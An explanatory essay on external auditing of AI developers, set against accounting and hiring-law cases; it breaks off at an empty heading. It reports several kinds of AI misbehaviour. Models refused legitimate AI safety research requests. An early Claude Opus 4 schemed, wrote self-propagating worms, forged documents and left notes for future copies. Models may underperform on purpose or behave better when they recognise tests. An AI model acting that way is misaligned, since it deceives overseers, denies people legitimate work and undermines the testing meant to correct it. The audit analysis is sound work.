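# What gives an external AI audit the power to contradict a developer

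## Self-certification, procedural compliance and external audit

In an external AI audit, a body outside an AI company checks the company's claims or conduct against a stated standard. The claims may concern safety (the model will not help a terrorist), fairness (a hiring tool treats men and women alike) or capability. Accountants do similar work for company finances, and test laboratories do it for toasters and toys. AI audits are new and mostly voluntary, and people use the word "audit" for checks that vary widely in strength.

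The differences between self-certification, procedural compliance and external audit become clear when there is a problem to report. An adverse finding is an auditor's conclusion that a claim is false, unsupported or overstated, or that a company falls short of a standard. An examiner who cannot reach such a conclusion, or cannot tell anyone about it, adds little to what the company says about itself.

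### What developers publish

A developer is the company that builds or sells the AI system under examination. Most of the debate about audits concerns "frontier" developers, those with the most capable general-purpose models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier models as those no more than a year behind the best available.

These companies already publish a good deal about safety. They usually release a new model with a system card, a report on the model's properties and risks that includes results from the company's own tests. A safety framework underlies the card and sets standing policy on which risks the company will measure and what it will do at given thresholds. Some companies now also publish periodic risk reports, in which they argue how large the risks from their models are.

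*Third-Party Assessments* (2025) is a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers. It describes a typical framework as having two stages. Company staff first test whether a model crosses a capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests them, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable for further training or release.

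Outsiders can check little of this. Anyone can use the public product and see how it behaves, but Brundage and colleagues point out that public documents rarely give the precise conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a full account of a safeguard helps people break it, and developers withhold details of their weapons threat models for that reason. Tests of the public product also miss the system that matters if a company uses its most dangerous model only internally, or gives selected customers a version with fewer safeguards. More capable models may also underperform on purpose during a test, which makes their answers weaker evidence of what they can do.

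### One claim, three procedures

Suppose a developer states that its model refuses to help make weapons. The details and figures that follow are invented to show what each procedure yields.

Self-certification is a developer's statement that its system or conduct meets a standard. For example, a safety team writes two thousand harmful requests, runs them, counts the refusals and reports in the system card that the model refused 99% of the time. The team may report this figure honestly, and it probably knows the model better than any outsider could. But the company chose the requests, decided what counts as a refusal, picked the version to test and decided to publish the result, so readers have to take its word for the figure.

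Procedural compliance means showing that required steps and documents exist, without testing whether they achieve their purpose. If a company's safety framework requires a weapons test before release, the checker asks for a dated test report, an executive's signature and minutes of the release meeting. The company passes if these are on file, even if all two thousand test requests were in English and the model gave weapons instructions to anyone who asked in Welsh. The check has some value, since it would catch a company that skipped the test altogether. But an outside firm can do the same check, so an outside signature does not by itself make it an audit.

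An external audit is an examination by an outside body that checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard, using evidence not chosen solely by the developer. Suppose a developer claims that its model refuses to help with weapons. The auditor first establishes whether "weapons" includes rifles as well as nerve agents, whether "help" includes facts from any school textbook, and how many failures in a thousand would make the claim false. The auditor then asks for the version of the model that customers use, the logs of the original test and the records of past incidents, reruns a sample of the old requests, and writes new ones in other languages or spread over many messages. A chemist judges whether the answers would work. The audit produces a finding with reasons. It might conclude that the claim holds for direct requests in English, but that "refuses" is an overstatement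 because the model complies with one in fifteen requests that an attacker has split into innocent-looking parts. The developer's own team might have found the same thing, but the public might not have heard about it.

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit more narrowly, as using deep, secure access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. An examination that uses only the public product, however hostile or careful, does not meet this definition, though it meets the wider one provided the developer did not choose the evidence.

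### Who examines developers

One outside examiner, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), is a donor-funded nonprofit that studies whether developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research tests models for scheming and deception, and the firm Irregular tests their ability to carry out cyberattacks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) lists Apollo and Irregular among the outside evaluators whose work developers rely on. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests some models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit it and its American counterpart with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

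The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works mostly on the idea of auditing. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI's policy staff, launched it in January 2026. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), its founding principle is that AI companies should not grade their own homework. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that is trying to make outside auditing of frontier AI effective and universal.

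Accounting and certification firms examine developers for security credentials such as ISO certificates and SOC 2 reports, which the developers then show to customers. These credentials attest to how a company manages information security. A developer could legitimately hold both even if no outsider had tested its claim about weapons.

### Evaluation, review, investigation

Much of what these bodies do is not an audit, and often is not meant to be. An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do, and produces a measurement. A model's 60% score on a virology exam, for example, becomes audit evidence only when someone compares it with the developer's statement that the model gives no meaningful help with pathogens and judges whether the score contradicts it.

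Red-teaming is a structured attempt to get past a model's safeguards with the methods a malicious user might try. One success refutes a claim that the model always refuses, but a failed attempt proves much less because, as Brundage and colleagues note, the results depend on the attackers' skill.

Other outsiders check the developer's work without doing much testing of their own, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three ways of doing this. In replication, assessors rerun the developer's tests with the same prompts and scoring, usually where a result is surprising or close to a threshold. They may discover a coding error or a biased scoring method, but they need a nearly identical model and complete records, which are both hard to obtain. In a methodology review, they ask whether the test measures the right thing. For example, questions about pathogens may test general microbiology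 but reveal little about the ability to build a weapon. Such a review cannot catch mistakes that arise when the test runs. In a holistic review, assessors examine the developer's whole argument, from evidence to conclusion, for weak inferences and unstated assumptions. Because all three methods work within the developer's own framework, reviewers can show that the argument is bad but may well miss a danger the developer never considered.

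An incident investigation starts with something that went wrong and works back to the cause. It may show that a safety claim was false, although testing such claims is not its purpose. One organization may do several of these jobs. METR, for example, describes its work with AI developers as a mix of evaluations, incident investigations and other published assessments.

Confusion between these kinds of work once led METR to issue a correction. Its staff, then part of the Alignment Research Center, had tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and people had begun to call METR an auditor. METR replied that it had never meant to claim it had audited anything. The tests were informal pilots or research collaborations. Its staff worked under non-disclosure agreements, with no right to share their findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that the results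 would affect whether the models were released. They also could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on a chosen task), and they never had the version that OpenAI released.

Those gaps are serious given the weapons claim. A tester who found that the model readily gave dangerous help could have told only OpenAI. Yet people who hear that an outside body "audited" a model will assume that someone would have made such a finding public. Calling the work an audit does harm when its terms rule out that disclosure.

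METR's role has since changed. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) announced new regular assessments, in partnership with AI companies, of the risk that humans lose control of frontier systems. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first real audits, at the lowest of their four levels of assurance. So whether a piece of work is an audit depends more on its terms than on who does it.

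### First, second and third parties

Professional product assessors also classify assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the organisation examines itself. In a second-party assessment, someone with a stake in the organisation examines it, typically a customer, such as a bank that tests a model before buying it. A third party is independent of both supplier and buyer. Self-certification is always first-party and an external audit should be third-party, while a procedural check can be any of the three. Some assessments fit these categories poorly. When OpenAI and Anthropic assessed each other's systems, each was external to the other but hardly disinterested, because they compete directly and each expected to be examined in turn.

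Internal audit is a stricter form of first-party assessment. Gomez and colleagues describe it as a function that examines a company's governance, risk management and controls and reports directly to the board, so that it does not depend on the managers it checks. It is standard in listed companies and financial firms. By design, internal auditors have unrestricted access to company information, so they can check more deeply and continuously than most outsiders. An internal auditor checking the weapons claim could read the safety team's messages and see which tests the team dropped. The auditor could then tell the directors that the published figure is misleading, but the directors would decide who else to tell.

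Gomez and colleagues want frontier developers to consider such a function because the outside checks they found were narrow and technical, covering particular model capabilities, particular safeguards and security certificates. They saw little evidence that anyone was providing assurance about how the companies govern themselves or whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

### Self-certification in European law

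The European Union's AI Act establishes a legal procedure for self-certification. The Act imposes requirements on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that count, among them biometrics, hiring, education, credit scoring and the administration of justice. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must show that the system meets the requirements. Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, providers of every Annex III system outside biometrics do this by "internal control", without a notified body, which is an outside assessor designated by a public authority.

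Annex VI of the Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, sets out the steps of the internal control procedure. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks its design and development process. Nobody else reviews the system during the procedure, although regulators have powers to investigate afterwards.

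Biometric systems face a somewhat stricter rule. Their providers may use internal control only if they have fully applied the relevant official standards. Otherwise they must use a notified body, though they can generally choose which one. The European Commission can also require notified-body assessment for the other Annex III uses, but it must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether there are enough notified bodies.

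None of these providers has to certify anything yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU product law, such as medical devices. It amended the paragraph of Article 43 on those products but did not change the paragraph on internal control. The internal-control route does not apply to frontier models themselves, because the Act covers general-purpose models in a separate chapter. A company that builds a hiring tool on top of a frontier model would self-certify the tool.

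### How current assessments compare with those of other industries

Brundage and colleagues surveyed outside assessment of frontier AI as of December 2025 and judged it weaker than the scrutiny of aircraft, food or company accounts, partly because evaluators had limited access. Most had only black-box access, which let them send the model inputs and read its outputs but not see its internals. They worked under one-off confidential contracts whose terms neither regulators nor the public could usually read. They tested systems at a single point in time, and companies kept updating those systems without inviting them back. System cards sometimes mentioned outside testers without naming them, so readers could not tell whom to ask about the tests. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on a company's goodwill for access and sometimes for money, so a tester who offended a company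 could expect fewer invitations.

In finance, external auditors routinely read highly sensitive records under rules that apply to every client, though this did not prevent the Enron scandal. The paper presents Boeing's 737 MAX disasters as a warning about self-certification, showing what can happen when a regulator defers too far to a manufacturer's own certification and commercial pressure overrides safety concerns.

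The Frontier Model Forum is more cautious about third-party assessment, which it says can complement a developer's internal safety processes but not replace them, because internal teams know their own systems deeply. It adds that few outside bodies can yet do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the results are hard to compare without technical standards. These are fair points, and Brundage and colleagues also say that auditing does not replace internal safety work.

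The main disagreement is over who decides how an assessment is run. In the Forum's account, developers bring in assessors where appropriate, with the timing and depth that seem most useful, and one of the assessors' functions is to lend the developer extra expertise or staff. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and they want auditors to set their own measures. Neither side is neutral, since the Forum represents the companies under examination, while Brundage runs AVERI and several of his co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems. But under the Forum's arrangement, a developer could take a great deal of expert outside help and still never let anyone test the weapons claim in its system card.

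## What the power to contradict consists of

An auditor's power to contradict a developer is the probability that a false claim by the developer leads to an adverse finding that reaches someone able to act on it. Four things have to happen for that:

1. Detect: the auditor comes across evidence that the claim is false.
2. Conclude: the auditor judges the evidence good enough for a finding, and doesn't file it away as an oddity.
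3. State: the auditor tells someone outside the audit team, in words that the developer has not watered down.
4. Have effect: the finding reaches a person who can do something about it, such as the executive who decides on a release, a regulator or a customer, while there is still something to decide.

Accounting researchers have long used a shorter version. In 1981, DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. *Measuring Audit Quality*, by Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, describes this as one of the two most cited definitions. AI audits need the other two steps spelled out because evidence about a model often remains ambiguous after it is found, and an unfavorable report seldom leads to any action by itself.

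The chances of success at each step multiply, so a low chance at any step makes the overall chance low. An auditor with a 90% chance of success at each of four steps exposes about 66% of false claims. If the chance at any step is zero, the auditor exposes none.

Apollo Research did not reach a conclusion about Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo received one early version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. Its preliminary tests found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model remarked so frequently on the possibility of being in a test that Apollo could infer little from its good conduct. Better experiments would have taken a long time, so Apollo gave no formal assessment, and in the summary it co-wrote, it told readers not to treat the testing as evidence for or against the model. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists the system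 card's date as 5 February, twelve days after Apollo first had access.

Cases where an auditor fails to state its conclusions publicly are harder to find, since outsiders rarely hear about them. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic approved the review without redactions, but if it had used the veto, readers might never have known the review existed.

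### What a pass is worth

Suppose developers make 1,000 claims, of which 200 are false, and true claims always pass. Under self-certification, the false claims pass too. Two auditors each detect 80% of the false claims, or 160, but one reports only a quarter of what it detects and the other reports all of it. Assume every reported finding reaches someone who can act on it.

| | Self-certification | Auditor who reports a quarter | Auditor who reports everything |
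|---|---|---|---|
| False claims exposed | 0 | 40 | 160 |
| Claims that pass | 1,000 | 960 | 840 |
| False claims among those that pass | 200 | 160 | 40 |
| Chance that a passed claim is false | 20% | 16.7% | 4.8% |

In general, if a share *q* of claims is false and the auditor's power is *r*, the chance that a passed claim is false is *q*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *qr*). The two auditors are equally skilled, yet a pass from the one who reports only a quarter of the false claims it detects is hardly better evidence than the developer's own word. More skill would barely help. If that auditor detected every false claim and still reported only a quarter of them, the chance that a passed claim is false would fall only to 15.8%.

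The example assumes that auditors never condemn true claims. If the auditor that reports everything also condemned one true claim in ten, 80 of its 240 adverse findings would be wrong. An auditor that condemned every claim would have perfect power to contradict, but its findings wouldn't help anyone distinguish true claims from false ones. The example also holds the share of false claims at 20%, although developers who expect exposure will presumably make fewer false claims.

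A 2010 test of Energy Star, the US government's label for energy-efficient goods, gives a real detection rate for a self-certification scheme outside AI. GAO, Congress's investigative agency, set up four bogus manufacturers and submitted 20 fictitious products. The programme certified 15, including a gas-powered alarm clock, rejected two and left three unanswered, so it caught two of the 17 false claims it ruled on. At that rate, a claim that passed in the example above would still have an 18% chance of being false. GAO designed its applications to deceive, so the test measures how well the scheme caught false claims, not how often real manufacturers made them. Wendt reports in *Energy Star Beefs Up Requirements and Enforcement* that the programme had relied mainly on manufacturers policing themselves and overhauled certification afterwards.

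### Facts, inferences, judgements and safeguards

How likely an auditor is to get as far as a conclusion depends a good deal on what kind of claim is in dispute.

An auditor can most easily contradict a developer on facts, provided it can see the records. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in an internal survey as a "no", an error that is hard to dispute.

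An inference can be wrong even if every fact behind it is right. Anthropic had used the survey, which asked about use of its models, to help argue that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. It also objected that the argument had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. An auditor can make criticisms like these without running the model, but they don't disprove the conclusion. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed that the risk was very low because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

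Judgements that a model has not crossed a danger threshold are the hardest to contradict, because the wording of the threshold usually leaves room for interpretation and the evidence is indirect. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove cleanly, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. An auditor who disagrees therefore tends to offer only another judgement. For example, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it "plausible" that they had crossed an early warning threshold, a finding mild enough for a developer to tolerate. Cotra recommends that evaluators publish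 as much of the underlying evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own view and judge which evaluators are good.

It is easier to show that a safeguard is inadequate than that it is adequate because, as with red-teaming, a successful attack proves far more than a failed one. Even a developer can miss a gap in its own safeguard for a long time. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap, which it had not noticed earlier, in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use.

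Auditors can also dispute whether safety tests, which are themselves a kind of safeguard, are sensitive enough. This was the main disagreement when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR worried that the model behaved better because it recognised the tests, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. It still agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. An auditor who has to report before release doesn't have that reassurance. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests of this kind as nascent, because they have to establish whether a model will misbehave, whereas older tests measure only what it can do.

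### Why a report the developer controls adds little

The general argument for outside auditors with real power has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A report informs its readers only if it could have come out otherwise.
2. A developer that controls the outcome of a report removes that possibility.
3. So a report whose outcome the developer controls adds little to what readers already knew.

The first premise needs tightening, because a coin toss could also have come out otherwise, and it is no evidence about the claim. A pass is informative if a true claim is more likely to pass than a false one. In the worked example, the odds that a claim is true start at 4 to 1. Self-certification passes true and false claims alike, so the odds stay there. The auditor who reports everything passes all the true claims and a fifth of the false ones. A true claim is then five times as likely to pass as a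 false one, so a pass raises the odds to 20 to 1. A pass from the auditor who reports a quarter raises them only to 5 to 1.

The second premise is too strong. A developer with complete control over a report can still publish embarrassing findings about itself, and readers should take such an admission seriously. But when a report is favourable, readers cannot tell whether the developer would have published an unfavourable one. This is why the conclusion is worded with "little" and not "nothing".

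Even with that amendment, the argument may undervalue process checks. A team that must date its test reports and sign its release decisions will probably skip fewer steps, and a court will have the records if it later asks what the company knew. METR, an outsider, could dispute Anthropic's survey because Anthropic had written up the results. Good records make it easier to contradict a developer later, but somebody still has to read them critically and object, as METR did.

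Another objection is that friendly auditors learn more than hostile ones, and there is good evidence for this. In 2025 METR sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" while evaluating GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) records that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get employee-like access, which no hostile outsider gets, to close the gap between the evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

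Cooperation does make an auditor more likely to detect a false claim and conclude that it is false, but it can make the auditor less likely to state that conclusion. Suppose a friendly auditor detects 95% of false claims and reports half of them, while a hostile one detects 50% and reports them all. The friendly auditor exposes 47.5% of false claims, nearly the same as the hostile auditor's 50%. If the friendly auditor could publish freely, a claim that passed the audit would have only a 1.2% chance of being false. The objection is therefore a reason to protect cooperative auditors' right to report, but it doesn't show that they can do without that right.

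Some people would rely on reputation instead, because a developer that expects to publish risk reports for years has reason not to get caught lying in one. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), was at first sceptical of these reports but changed his mind because Anthropic was revealing alarming things that it did not have to disclose. He approved of them only "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Reputation cannot justify that presumption, because it suffers only when somebody exposes a lie. It therefore works best where an outsider might expose one. Reputational pressure also doesn't affect all developers equally. Fortune (2025) reported that Google and OpenAI had both drawn criticism because the model cards for their latest models were late or missing.

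Private criticism is the hardest case for the argument, because it can work without a public report. The UK AI Security Institute told Anthropic that two of its models refused some requests to help with AI safety research. Anthropic's staff had reported no such obstacle in their own work, except that they occasionally had to reword a prompt. Anthropic reproduced the problem and cut refusals in its own test from around 60% to 14% in Opus 4.6. Refusals also fell sharply in the Institute's separate tests, to 26%.

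That counts as power under this section's definition, since the developer is able to act. But Anthropic had good reason to want this fixed, because a model that refuses legitimate work is a worse product. Private criticism is weakest where the remedy would delay a release or cost money, and outsiders cannot count the criticisms that a company heard and ignored. Such criticism can make a model safer without giving outsiders more reason to believe the developer.

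### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's own document describes the best-known case of an outside evaluator telling a developer not to release a model. In the spring of 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo reported that the model engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In the test scenarios, the model tried to write self-propagating worms, forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice and that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It still advised against deploying this version, internally or externally.

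Anthropic included Apollo's advice and its own reply in the system card it published with the finished model on 22 May 2025. Its staff had seen much the same behaviour and attributed most of it to the early version's excessive readiness to obey harmful instructions, a known fault that Anthropic had not yet fixed when Apollo ran its tests. Most of those tests also told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", in settings with placeholder company names. Anthropic still called the increase in this behaviour over an earlier Claude model highly concerning.

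Anthropic followed the advice in the sense that it released a later version, after more work on the fault. It is unclear how much Apollo influenced that decision, because Anthropic already knew about the problem and was still training the model. The advice was also easy to follow, because it concerned an unfinished version and contradicted nothing Anthropic had said publicly.

Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model and again relied on its own assessment. It wrote that it believed, based on similar scenarios, that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. A contributor to the forum thread *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it a strange choice not to bring Apollo back after such a warning, but added that companies that admit no risks at all are far worse.

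Apollo Research tested the finished model after its release, and *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* compares it with the earlier version. When the test simply gave the model a goal, or none, the rate of scheming (covertly working against its developers' or users' wishes) fell by about half but stayed higher than for any model in Anthropic's Sonnet line. When the test told the model that nothing except its goal mattered, Apollo found no significant change. These results make Anthropic's statement that the model was "roughly in line" with others look generous, at least for the strongly worded tests, which Anthropic had criticised as artificial.

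Apollo also remains unsure whether its advice was right or overcautious. It did not know how Anthropic had trained the model, which of the company's safety levels applied or what protections would be in place when the model was used, and it found it hard to base a real-world recommendation on toy scenarios. It now describes its advice as a "soft recommendation" to investigate and do more safety training first, and says it should have been more specific. Even with dramatic evidence, then, Apollo struggled to draw a firm conclusion from what it had detected, and better access might have helped.

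The public knows about the advice because Anthropic chose to publish it, at a time when rivals were publishing their model cards late or not at all. Anyone could have tested the released model, but Apollo needed Anthropic's permission to publish its results for the early version. Without those results, outsiders could not have seen how much the model had changed before release.

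## How audits become documentation exercises

Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it could not tell how much the model's good behaviour in tests meant. Governments have long had similar trouble with schools, employers and privacy. They want good teaching or fair hiring, cannot measure it well, and so ask for a process that ought to produce it. An auditor then checks the process. Over time the check can become an exercise in producing documents, even if nobody lies.

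### From outcome to paperwork

Suppose a government wants universities to teach well. Exam results also depend on the students and the marking, so rather than measure teaching, the government requires every department to review its courses once a year. Inspectors cannot attend all the reviews, so they check each department's form, minutes and list of agreed improvements. A department that meets for ten minutes will pass if it keeps excellent records, even though one that argues about its courses all summer will fail if it writes nothing down. Within a few years somebody has made a template, and most departments know what good minutes look like.

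The anthropologists Cris Shore and Susan Wright worked in British universities at the time. In CaMP Anthropology's *Cris Shore and Susan Wright discuss their book, Audit Culture* (2026), they recall schools, universities and charities creating paper trails, records and minutes to make themselves "supposedly auditable". This work took academics away from the teaching, research and pastoral care they thought mattered.

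The best-known account of this process is *The Audit Society* (1999) by Michael Power, an accounting professor at LSE. Power argues that demands for accountability led organisations to formalise their performance so that auditors could examine it, often with harmful side effects. According to a summary by LSE, the state was moving from governing directly to governing through regulators and organisations' own internal controls. Auditors therefore shifted from examining the work itself to examining the systems that were supposed to control it.

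The documents also lose value as evidence. In an invented example, 90% of departments that take their reviews seriously can produce the minutes, but only 30% of the others can. If the odds that a department is serious are 4 to 1 before an inspector checks, seeing the minutes raises them to 12 to 1. Once the template has circulated, those shares rise to 95% and 90%, and the same check raises the odds only to about 4.2 to 1.

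Power explains how organisations adapt to auditors, but Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, showed that legal standards can also adapt to organisations. She studied American civil rights law, which forbids discrimination at work but leaves much of what an employer must do unclear. Employers responded with written policies, grievance procedures and equal-opportunity offices. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an essay on Edelman's book *Working Law*, describes the result as practices that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it. Judges came to treat those practices as signs of compliance, so employers had in effect helped to write the rule that courts applied to them. *Laurie Edelman scholarship and mentorship in action* recalls her warning against inferring compliance from ineffective "symbolic structures".

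*Let's Talk* (2019), which applies Edelman's book to financial regulation, identifies three conditions that make symbolic compliance more likely: ambiguous law, a lack of clear outcome measures, and the presence of legal intermediaries, meaning the lawyers and other professionals who tell an organisation what the law requires.

In AI, this problem is usually called "audit washing", by analogy with greenwashing. Goodman and Trehu (2022), in *AI Audit Washing and Accountability*, observed that governments were adopting or considering mandatory audits of algorithms, hoping to make firms accountable for harm. They thought this hope was premature because "audit" had no settled meaning in the field and few auditors were independent. A weak audit could then do more damage than none by reassuring people about a system nobody had properly examined. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024)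 warns of "safety washing" for similar reasons, but recommends auditing the whole development process as well as the finished product. A process audit can still be serious, provided the auditor asks whether the process works.

### PwC's assessments of Facebook

In 2011 Facebook settled charges by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that it had deceived users about their privacy. The settlement order, which became final in 2012, required Facebook to run a comprehensive privacy programme and to have an outside assessor report on it every two years. Facebook used the accounting firm PwC.

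PwC's report on the two years to 11 February 2017 stated that Facebook's privacy controls "were operating with sufficient effectiveness" to give reasonable assurance that they protected users' information. EPIC (2018), a privacy advocacy group that obtained a redacted copy through a freedom-of-information request, pointed out that PwC wrote this after the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had harvested the data of 87 million Facebook users. Most of them had never taken the personality quiz used to collect the data, which also gathered information about quiz-takers' friends. Facebook learned of the harvesting in late 2015, during the period PwC assessed. David Vladeck, a former FTC official who had signed the original settlement, called the affair a "serious breach" of it, according to CPO Magazine.

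PwC's opinion was "based upon the Facebook Privacy Program set forth in Management's Assertion", as quoted in MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers*. In an engagement of this kind, managers list the company's controls and assert that they work, and the accountants test the controls on that list. Even if they test competently, the accountants have nothing to test for a danger that managers left out, and a control can work as described without protecting anyone.

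Facebook, for example, had a setting that limited what friends' apps could collect, and people who found it could use it. At a Senate hearing in April 2018, Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada argued that Facebook had not met the order's requirements, because it had buried user consent in the settings. An assessor could still approve the setting by checking that it operated, without asking whether users had really consented.

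PwC has some defence. The quiz had collected much of the data in 2014, before the assessment period began, and accountants have never meant "reasonable assurance" as a guarantee. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* also noted that it is unclear whether Facebook told PwC what it knew. If Facebook did not, the assessment depended on disclosures that the company could withhold. It would be worse if PwC did know, because it then apparently saw no conflict between the misuse and its opinion.

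The FTC changed the terms in 2019, when Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle allegations that it had violated the earlier order. Under the new order, the assessor must gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not base any finding primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor. Facebook must also tell the FTC and the assessor within 30 days of discovering that an outside company has improperly obtained or used the data of 500 or more users. It would therefore have to disclose a case like Cambridge Analytica to a future assessor, though the assessor's task is still to assess Facebook's privacy programme.

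### New York's hiring algorithms

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It covers automated tools that help employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor examine it every year, post a summary of the results on its website and notify candidates about the tool. The duty falls on the employer, although the tool's developer usually holds the data and the code.

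The main statistic is the impact ratio. Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is their 30% selection rate divided by the men's 40%, or 0.75. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb American regulators use in applying federal anti-discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. For tools that produce scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median.

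Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, attaches no consequence to a low one, and gives no guidance on how to fix a biased tool. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, has met the audit requirement and may keep using the tool, while one whose tool scores 1.0 but who forgets to post the summary has broken the law and faces a fine. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or religion. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the people a tool selects are good at the job.

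The sponsors hoped that publicity would warn off applicants and embarrass employers, which could only happen if employers published their audits. To test whether they did, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students look for audit reports and notices as job seekers would. Each student spent up to half an hour per company searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. Among 391 employers, the researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample leans towards companies that recruit Cornell graduates, and the students could not see notices that employers send only after someone applies.

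Wright and colleagues caution that these low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two companies can therefore use the same software when only one of them needs an audit, and each company decides for itself whether the law applies. Of the 26 companies that answered a follow-up email, 23 said it did not apply to them. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the company broke the law or was not required to have one, a situation the researchers call "null compliance."

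Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues counted were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, however, people in the auditing business reported that many hiring tools on the market, if not most, fail the four-fifths rule, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Declining could be rational, because the fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year for a single one, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case that costs far more.

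In a larger collection of audits, the tools look worse and employers look slightly more candid. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours finding 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure is not directly comparable with nine in 386, because one audit contains many ratios, but it shows that some employers publish unfavourable results.

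The published results are hard to interpret because in 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 34 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.85, which is above the 0.8 threshold, and another 20 applicants did not state their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's rate falls to 34 in 120 and the ratio to 0.71. If the tool advanced all 20, the women's rate rises to 54 in 120 and the ratio to 1.13. Gerchick and colleagues calculated limits like these for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. These limits rest on an extreme assumption, as they acknowledge. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

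Some audits had little connection to actual hiring. The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores come out about equal across groups, so the ratios tend towards 1 however the tool treats real applicants. The rules also let employers pool data, so an employer can post an audit that contains little or nothing about its own applicants. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone.

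### Auditors and enforcers in New York

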